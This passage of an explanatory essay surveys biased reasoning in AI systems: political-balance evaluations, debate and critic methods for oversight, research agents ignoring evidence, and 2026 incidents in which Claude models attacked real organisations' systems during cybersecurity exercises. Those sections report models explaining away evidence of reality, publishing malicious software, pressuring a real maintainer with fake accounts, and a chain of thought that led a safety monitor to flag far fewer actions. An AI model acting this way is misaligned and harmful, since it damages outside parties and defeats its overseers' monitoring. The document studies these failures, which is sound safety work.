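Two developers published tests of political balance in late 2025. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test. The company's evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and a request to argue for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

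| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The first column measures whether a model writes equally well for both sides on request. Unlike the ideological Turing test, it would count two equally detailed caricatures as balanced. The second column is closer to what a model does unprompted. A low figure there isn't always a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the objections.

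One of Anthropic's models graded the company's own models, so a preference for familiar text could have raised their scores. GPT-5 agreed with the grader on 92% of the sampled pairs, which makes a large effect unlikely. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The test conditions also differed, because Claude had instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

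In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI instead tested whether a user's wording biases a model's replies. Its roughly 500 questions covered 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. The grader was again a model, GPT-5, which scored the replies for five faults, including one-sided coverage, personal opinions and language that inflamed the user's own slant. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. All the models did worse on angry questions, particularly liberal ones.

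People who hold the views may judge differently. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the participants rated answers to questions rather than pairs of assigned arguments. A model can write equally well for both sides when asked and still lean one way when it isn't assigned a side.

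A model that changes its position because a question is worded differently isn't open-minded either, since it hasn't been given an argument. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political issues, using terms preferred by one side or the other. Changing the contested terms reversed which side open models supported in 16.9% of comparisons, and closed models in 4.2%. Building one side's assumptions into the question moved answers further, by 1.14 points on a five-point scale.

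### The hypothesis that nothing is going on

In science, the simplest rival to a claim that one thing affects another is the null hypothesis, that it has no effect. Bao and colleagues used a trained classifier to find null hypotheses in the proposals of their 26 models and in the original papers. Scientists rarely proposed one, and every model did so even less often. Research agents that could search the web also hardly ever did.

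The most likely cause is that journals publish positive findings more readily than null ones, so a model trained on published papers has seen few arguments that there is no effect. Scientists, by contrast, also see their own failed experiments. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the authors may have chosen a null hypothesis after seeing their data, while the models had only the puzzle and its background.

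This measures which hypotheses models generate unprompted. Any of the models could have written a null hypothesis if asked. An engineer could add "there is no effect" to every list of hypotheses, which would always include the most predictable rival.

The other rivals are harder to supply. Bao and colleagues found that models without a long chain of thought proposed very similar ideas to one another, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Models were also poor at judging which ideas were good. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, and they rated nearly every idea slightly above the middle of the scale.

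### Giving each side an advocate

If a reasoner will not raise a rival's case itself, another system can. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Such an experiment can measure whether hearing a rival's case changes the judge's mind, if the experimenters record the judge's opinion before and after the debate.

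In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of statements about them, with one true statement in each pair. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge picked a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

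After debates, the share of human judges who were right rose from 41% to 58%. When a single adviser argued for one assigned answer, true or false, the share went from 51% to 49%. Part of the rise after debates may be a return to guesswork, because the judges started below the 50% expected by chance, but they ended above it. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but letting judges discuss the debate afterward added nothing. The judges' moderate success in evaluating other people's arguments fits the argumentative theory.

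Results for model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. In another version, the prompt gave the judge a true or false belief about the topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when the belief was false and rose from 91% to 93% when it was true. Reading both sides pushed it further toward the belief it had been given, as one would expect from belief entrenchment, but it may have just been following the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief by the same instruction, improved from 4% to 20%.

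Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge assess a strong model's solutions. The strong model proposed and defended a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The critic, another copy of the model, could agree or disagree, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. Compared with hearing only the defence, adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

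In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had received a critique, reporting the disagreement without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models.

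Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. The critics were free to say what they thought, so the experiment doesn't test whether assigning someone to defend a view they reject helps. For the simplest kind of self-criticism, the results suggest an arrangement that takes little computation, in which one independent critic reads the answer once and the judge checks each objection.

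Debate may also be the wrong format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. This did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges, perhaps because they could learn more from the models' opposing arguments.

### When the better reasoner gives way

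Discussion can also spread mistakes. Sun and colleagues mention experiments by Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield (2025) in which weaker models misled stronger ones during a group debate. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how this can happen even among equally strong models. Panels of three or seven model judges read a debate and then discussed it. Some judges had a true belief in their prompt and others had a false one. The table shows how often judges in the minority gave up their answer.

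| Panel | Minority judge with a true belief | Minority judge with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 9% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 19% | 26% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11% | 28% |

In panels of copies, the judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence. In mixed panels, the judges who were wrong gave way more often, and this difference was clear with seven judges. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the different models or the different characters improved the discussion. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

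The judges with true beliefs responded to a rival's case, as an open-minded reasoner should, but they also responded to being outnumbered.

### Research that makes people surer

A person often makes the final check on an AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, tested simple methods for helping people evaluate a model's answers. Neither of their two experiments found an overall advantage for the method tested. In the main experiment, with or without the method, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing online research, even when those answers were wrong.

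Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work in which a simple method had seemed to help. They suggest that people had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows the answers to half the questions, and the model is right 80% of the time on each half. Together they would get 90% right, more than the model alone, even though the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the half they didn't know. If all the questions were too hard for the person, they would get 80% right by accepting the model's answers, without catching any of its mistakes.

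The experiments cover only simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about more elaborate ones such as debate. The rise in confidence is still a concern for anyone who relies on people to check a model's answers by searching the web. People who have just read an answer will probably search for that answer, which is a positive test, and a few web pages often seem to support a plausible mistake.

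## Studies of AI research agents at work

People who search the web to check an answer often just become surer of it. An AI research agent can make the same mistake, since it chooses its own tests and interprets the results. Ríos-García and colleagues, whose agent ruled out an isopropyl ester and then submitted it anyway, also measured how common such lapses are. Their April 2026 study covers more than 25,000 runs.

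They used OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 2025. They ran each model in two scaffolds. One had the model write out its thoughts along with its tool calls, and the other passed tool calls and results in a fixed format.

In four of the eight domains, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces, training a machine-learning model or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two groups. The best agents did almost perfectly on routine tasks with good guidance but scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the molecular-structure and ion tasks.

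### Counting ignored evidence

For a sample of just over 600 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, changes of belief or commitments. It then drew links between them, for instance from a test to its result and from the result to a conclusion. The researchers searched these diagrams for patterns, and counted a result as ignored evidence if it had no link to any later step. One agent, for example, retrieved a list of twenty candidate molecules and never used it.

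| Share of runs in which the agent... | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| never tested a hypothesis it had stated | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

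Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% figure counts runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. This makes the problem sound worse than it is, because longer runs are more likely to be counted. If an agent overlooks one result in twenty, it will overlook at least one in 64% of runs with twenty results, but in only 23% of runs with five. Claude made the most tool calls, which may partly explain why it had the worst rate despite performing best.

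Some of the ignored evidence was probably trivial, because every message from a tool counted as evidence, even a confirmation that a file had been saved. The labelling model was also instructed to leave out doubtful links, so an agent that used a result without saying so would appear to have ignored it. These rules may explain why agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on routine tasks but only 60% of runs on tasks that called for hypotheses. If agents ignored evidence mainly to protect a favoured hypothesis, one would expect the rate to be higher on the hypothesis tasks.

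The 26% figure includes runs in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it, so it isn't the share of refutations that agents accepted. A more useful comparison is that Claude revised a hypothesis in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, though both can happen in one run. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even against clear evidence, AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That describes the ester run well but is too strong for Claude in general.

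Three experts checked the labels in 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them. But the model had already assigned those labels, so the experts could easily accept a plausible one or overlook a missing link, which counts as ignored evidence.

Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to each task, whereas the agents reasoned in much the same way on every task. The researchers did not have chemists do the tasks, so the study doesn't show that people ignore less evidence than the agents do. Developers have also released much stronger models since.

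### The model and the program around it

The researchers also examined whether a better scaffold could fix these problems. They gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning needed in each domain, used the answers to estimate each model's abilities, and fitted a statistical model to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They concluded that changing the scaffold would not be enough and that developers would have to train models to reason better.

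The data don't fully support this claim, because the percentages measure success on the tasks, not how often an agent ignored evidence. Both scaffolds were also simple loops without a planner, a critic or a second agent, so the difference between them is weak evidence about a very different scaffold, such as one that makes the agent keep a running record of its hypotheses.

In another experiment, which is more informative about bias, they started new runs with steps copied from an earlier run, so the agent took over an investigation already under way. In the molecule and ion tasks, the first one or two steps of a successful run did not help. When the agent took over near the end of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less in those two tasks but stayed at 40% or more in the machine-learning task.

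The agents evidently had trouble escaping a bad line of reasoning, as one would expect if a model tends to stay committed to what it has already written. In the ion task, though, their difficulty may have had another cause. The copied tool calls actually ran, so the failed investigation had also used up part of a limited sample.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

Labels like these depend on what an agent writes down. Zhang and Li avoided this problem in October 2026 by testing agents on altered data. Their 18 multiple-choice questions came from published studies of gene activity in single cells. They removed the evidence in one version of the data, reversed it in another, and in a third only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. Agents gave the same answer on the shuffled data as on the original 98% of the time. This matched the rate when they repeated a question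 on unchanged data, so harmless editing did not make their answers less consistent.

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, and 83% even with no data. Zhang and Li then applied a stricter standard, which required an agent to answer correctly on the original data, change its answer or report a problem when the evidence was missing, and follow the data when it supported the opposite answer. The Claude agents met this standard 41% of the time.

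The question about endothelial cells shows how the standard works. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. Zhang and Li scored each gene by its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 scored highest, and all sixteen runs, across five models, chose it. They still chose PECAM1 after the researchers deleted it from the file. The three runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 then reported that the data couldn't settle the question, while the other thirteen reported partial support. The three Haiku runs also switched to PAX7 when the researchers swapped the measurements for PECAM1 and PAX7. Only those three runs met the stricter standard, although all sixteen were right on the original data.

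Some of this came from the multiple-choice format, which let agents answer by elimination. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents kept 77% of their credit after the evidence was removed, but only 31% when Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient. The agents never chose that option with the original data, so it didn't make them overly cautious. It made less difference with reversed data, where credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

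### Bias or textbook knowledge

Keeping a textbook answer when one file contradicts it can be sensible. The tendon question asked which marker "was used" to identify endothelial cells. That is a question about a published study, so the answer is PECAM1 whatever an altered file contains. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO, the gene for rhodopsin, appeared about 70 times as active in the eye's cone cells as in its rods. It decided that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods". The agent was right to distrust the file, because rods make rhodopsin and the researchers had moved the measurements.

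Contrary data also seems to have made the agents less sure, as it should if they had a sound prior. Zhang and Li asked them whether the data supported their answer. Agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the data. Those that kept the old answer had mostly not mentioned their doubts until they were asked directly.

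Other results are harder to reconcile with a sound prior. Some reversals looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells. A reasoner who rejects only implausible data should accept these much more readily, but the Claude agents followed them in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% overall. The agents were also no more resistant on questions they could answer without data, following the reversed data in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others.

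The test with hidden gene names helps to identify the cause. These are the Claude agents' results on the ten questions that Zhang and Li used for it:

| | Real gene names | Meaningless codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Met the stricter standard | 39% | 69% |

Lack of skill can't explain the resistance. But the codes remove a sound prior as well as any bias, so even an ideal reasoner would follow the data more often without the names. The experiment therefore suggests that prior knowledge caused the resistance, but not that the agents gave that knowledge too much weight. To test that, an experimenter could give an agent several independent files that contradict the textbook and check whether its confidence in the textbook falls with each one by as much as Bayes' rule requires.

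### Altered laws of physics

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (September 2026), Kargi Chauhan put agents in simulated worlds where the textbook law can be wrong. An agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, received a table of measurements with neutral variable names and had to state the law behind them. One world has a familiar version, where gravity weakens with the square of distance, as Newton found, and an altered version, where it weakens with distance to the power 2.3. A program used the agent's law to predict motion at later times and from a new starting point. A separate check determined whether the law had the right form.

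The study is an unfinished pilot. Chauhan planned 60 trials and had graded 22, two with familiar laws and 20 with altered ones. The agent succeeded in both familiar trials. In the altered trials, its law predicted well enough to pass in eight and had the right form in five. Two familiar trials are far too few to show how much harder the altered laws are.

In one of these trials, the drag on a moving object increased with its speed to the power 1.6. The agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but reported linear drag because that was simpler. Its law still passed both prediction tests. The agent's laws passed in all five drag trials, though only one had the right form.

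Preferring a simple law is not a bias in itself, since a more flexible law can always fit random noise a little better. Statisticians have ways to decide how much simplicity is worth. Under the one that Chauhan plans to use, a law with one extra adjustable number is better if

N × ln(squared error of the simple law ÷ squared error of the flexible law) > ln N

where N is the number of observations. With 100 observations, the flexible law wins as soon as the simple law's squared error is about 5% larger. Chauhan had not finished this comparison, so it remains possible that the data barely distinguished the two drag laws and the agent made a reasonable choice.

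In one gravity trial, the agent did give up Newton's familiar inverse-square law. It noticed that the orbit's closest point to the centre kept shifting, which would not happen under that law in such a simple system, so it rejected an exponent of 2 and estimated 2.30. The agent found the right form of the law in four of the five gravity trials, but in three of those four its predictions drifted too far over many orbits to pass.

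The agent may have changed its mind about gravity but not about drag because the evidence on gravity was clearer. A shifting orbit is easy to notice, while objects slowing down under different drag laws can follow similar paths. Chauhan plans 40 more trials that vary how much the data reveal about gravity and springs. These trials could show how much evidence it takes to move an agent away from a familiar law, which none of the finished experiments measures.

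### Explanations that an agent's own data contradict

An agent can also defend a theory that it did not get from a textbook. In *Position*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulated detector in ice that records light from passing particles. The agents had to find out whether the timing of the light can distinguish muons from electrons. Twenty runs used Claude Opus 4.6 and eight used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In seven of the 28 runs, the result held up where the agent had tested it, but the agent defended it with a claim that its own data contradicted.

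In three of these runs, the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They had measured how much of each event's light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of the event, which at 10 metres from the detector averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. Muons actually produce the sharper burst, with 37% of their light arriving in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electrons.

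The agents' measure was misleading because electrons produced about eight times as much light, including a few very late arrivals that lengthened the event. A quarter of a longer event lasts longer, so it includes more of the light. At 25 metres, where both particles produced little light, the difference disappeared. None of the three agents counted the light in a fixed time window, which would have exposed the error. These were three of only five runs with that prompt, all on the same model. A laboratory that relied on agreement between copies could have taken the mistake for a confirmed finding.

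In five other runs, Eulig put a false claim about the light into the instructions. All five agents tested and rejected it. One of them then decided to use the spread of the arrival times, saying that geometry alone spreads the muons' light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds. It had checked someone else's claim against the data but not its own, much as the models in *Self-Correction Bench* corrected errors more often in other people's text than in their own. This was a single run, so it only illustrates the pattern.

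Telling agents to ask what could be wrong had mixed results. With a five-step procedure that included this question, none of five Opus runs defended a contradicted explanation, while three of five did without it. But four of the five runs with the procedure gave no explanation for the measure they chose, so they had none to defend. Both Gemini runs with the procedure defended a contradicted explanation.

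Only Eulig judged the runs, and no physicists did the task for comparison. Anyone can easily verify the contradictions, though, by recomputing the numbers from the released data. In four of the seven cases, applying the agent's explanation at a distance the agent had not used to support it was enough to reveal the contradiction.

### How agents like these can make discoveries

AI systems have nevertheless made discoveries in 2026, most clearly in mathematics, where they have proved theorems that people had failed to prove. They have also produced results in other sciences. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) mention a system of agents that proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease.

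Bisht and colleagues argue that what matters is how quickly and completely a system can find out that it is wrong. In mathematics, a proof assistant program checks every step and either accepts the proof or reports an error within seconds. In materials research, a simulation may take hours and give only a rough indication of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. They therefore accept that AI can work autonomously in mathematics but deny that current agents are built to do so in the natural sciences. Two of them, Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka, also worked on the study of 25,000 runs, so the two papers are not independent.

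An agent's carelessness matters less when a reliable outside check is available. If an agent solves a problem in half of its attempts, the chance that five attempts all succeed is only 3%, but the chance that at least one does is 97%. A user who can't check the answers doesn't know which to trust, but a reliable check identifies a correct one, so a single success is enough, however badly the agent reasoned in the other four attempts.

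The check has to be very good when right answers are rare. If a share q of an agent's answers are right, and a check accepts all of those along with a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)

Suppose 2% of the answers are right. If a check accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, 95% of the answers it accepts will be right. If it accepts one in ten, only 17% will be right. A proof assistant is like the stricter check, while a quick simulation of a new material may be closer to the looser one.

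A proof assistant also checks the argument, so a bad proof can't pass just because its conclusion is true. Checks in the natural sciences often test only predictions, which is how linear drag passed Chauhan's tests. A test on new data from 10 metres would not have exposed the mistake about electrons.

In the natural-science successes that Bisht and colleagues discuss, human researchers also did part of the reasoning outside the laboratory's tests. They chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success, so the systems had to make fewer of the open-ended judgments that Eulig's agents handled badly.

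No check can help if the agent never proposes the right answer, because q is then zero. Bisht and colleagues worry that models trained on published papers will avoid ideas that contradict them. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who observed a crystal pattern in 1982 that the accepted theory ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. Other scientists were hostile to it for several years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

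## Incident reports of biased reasoning in real systems

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models explained away signs that the computers they were attacking belonged to real organisations. This can do more harm than explaining away a strange laboratory result, which mostly wastes time.

In cybersecurity exercises, the models had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Their prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, models got into outside systems.

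### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covers six of these runs. The company wrote that the models falsely believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

By the end of August, Anthropic suspected motivated reasoning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still partly blamed the misleading set-up and had not settled whether the models knowingly disregarded the evidence. In September, after a longer analysis, it named two failures: biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

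Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A model that honestly thinks it is in a simulation can write the same sentence as one that is rationalising, so readers can't tell them apart from the chain of thought alone.

### What Mythos 5 noticed

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Early in the run, the model met a check against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but concluded it was probably in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the sites' security, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was staged.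 When security scanners later installed the software, the model treated them as scripted actors.

Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only three results (1%) as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

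This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also hadn't read the false statement about internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation. But a reasoner should count that reason only once. Suppose the prompt justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each result was 1.2 times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Twenty-six independent results would then bring confidence below 50%. The run had almost 1,900 actions, though their results were not independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce many of them.

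Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, it said so in only about 15%, even though it had kept seeing signs of a real network.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to between 1 and 2%, dismissing the first figure as a lazy hedge. The question contained no evidence about the network, so the model had no reason to become more confident.

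### An honest mistake or a convenient belief

The models plausibly made an honest mistake. The prompt was false, and practice networks often contain realistic details. Many of Claude's training tasks also take place in simulations, so guessing "simulation" when uncertain has usually been right. Anthropic raises this as a possible source of the bias.

On the other reading, a model kept the belief because it permitted the task. The two readings predict different things:

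| Situation | Honest false belief | Belief kept because it permits the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges evidence | Its errors fall on both sides, once one allows for the prompt | Its errors favour continuing |
| It gets strong evidence that the target is real | It changes its mind and stops | It explains the evidence away |
| It gets an approved way to abandon the task | It carries on, seeing nothing wrong | It becomes readier to stop |

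A model might also act the same way whatever it believes. That would be recklessness, and its statements about a simulation would not explain its actions.

To test whether a false belief explained why Mythos 5 acted outside an exercise, Anthropic reran it from chosen points with altered evidence. When the model saw signs of a real network just before committing to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This looks more like recklessness than a false belief, because the model's behaviour didn't change with its stated belief.

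A more explicit message had more effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its view of the facts did affect its behavior when the facts were unambiguous.

Momentum may explain part of the behaviour. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. From outside, momentum could look the same as a wish to finish the task.

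Claude Opus 4.7's behavior fits the honest reading better. In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it engaged with the company's system. A notice that access was not permitted cut that rate from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. The model's belief about permission therefore seems to have guided its actions. It was still careless, since it questioned that permission in only 1.5% of replays.

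### The model that stopped

After its practice target shut down, an internal research model at Anthropic tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was dealing with a complete replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's system. It recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped, as one would hope, but only after hundreds more actions.

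In July, Anthropic noted cautiously that this was its newest model and that more advanced models might respond better. In replays starting from the moment of recognition, however, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might never stop if it accepted the same argument for continuing each time.

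The evidence did matter, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it always stopped.

In another test, they told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. The model always did so within four turns of finding its target down. When replayed from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. This supports the view that pressure to finish contributed to the bias, though a model that sincerely doubted the internet was real might also take the option to stop.

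When asked about its reasoning, the model always admitted at least some bias. These admissions are weak evidence, because the question already contained the claim that the model accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality. A sycophantic model would agree with that claim whether or not it was true.

### A replay with the facts added

In a separate incident in July 2026, during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so the configuration mistake behind the other incidents can't explain this one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of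 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code. The scaffold had been condensing earlier work into summaries, so they could add facts to a summary as though the model had already discovered them. They added up to 16 such facts, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools.

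With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A false belief about the target therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

The result also counts against the idea that the model needed a convenient belief, since removing the belief should then have stopped the attack. The model may have rebuilt the belief while working, and in some replays it did argue its way back to thinking it was in a simulation, but often it didn't raise the issue at all. A model has no need to rationalise harm it never considers, and across the models that attacked, possible harm to real people appeared in the chain of thought in only 11 to 57% of attacking runs.

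Telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked better than giving it the facts alone. When the researchers also added a section with that instruction, the model obeyed in 22 of 25 samples. Anthropic's single line about the public internet had been more effective than AISI's 16 additions, perhaps because it appeared in the latest result, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI's additions were in a summary of past work, and the model was already about to act.

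The best evidence for motivated reasoning in AISI's study comes from Mythos 5's arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. A human maintainer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of skill probably isn't the cause.

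The errors may look one-sided partly because the maintainer was a real person. A bad argument for "real" would have reached the right answer, and Sun and colleagues found that graders often miss flaws in arguments that do. Repeating the test with a simulated target would show whether the errors then run the other way.

Other models had similar problems. Six of the seven in the replay often attacked even after saying, in answer to a separate question, that the attack would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were being tested,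 so their better results may not carry over to real work.

### When a model's belief is sincere

One can call a belief sincere if it guides what the model does, responds to evidence and stays the same whoever is listening. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation did poorly on all three. Its actions barely changed when its stated belief did, and it explained away evidence against the belief. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

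That doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation described something as real. But the translations can contain false details, and Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive.

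The model may also have had no single belief, whereas Kunda's motivated reasoners sincerely believe their conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model would answer carefully when asked but act without that care when it resumed the task.

### What a few failures can establish

The Anthropic incidents show that biased reasoning of the kind seen in laboratory experiments can occur in long tasks with real victims. They can't show how common it is, because the company found them by searching for harm. A model that recognised it was on the real internet and stopped at once would not have produced an incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many of them gave a model the same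 opportunity.

Anthropic wrote in July that the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to would probably have alerted a person. This is plausible but untested, because no one put human security testers in the same position.

The company also designed most of the tests and used language models to grade the results. It has an interest in a mild diagnosis, though its September account was harsher than its July one. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check it. It signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight-week investigation. The agreement gives METR access to further transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. AISI's replay is more independent, although AISI researchers worked closely with Anthropic.

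Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its argument that the environment was simulated persuaded a monitor, another model that Anthropic used to check the transcript for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could see only the actions and their results, but about 1% when it could also read the chain of thought.

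## Attempts to build a less biased reasoner

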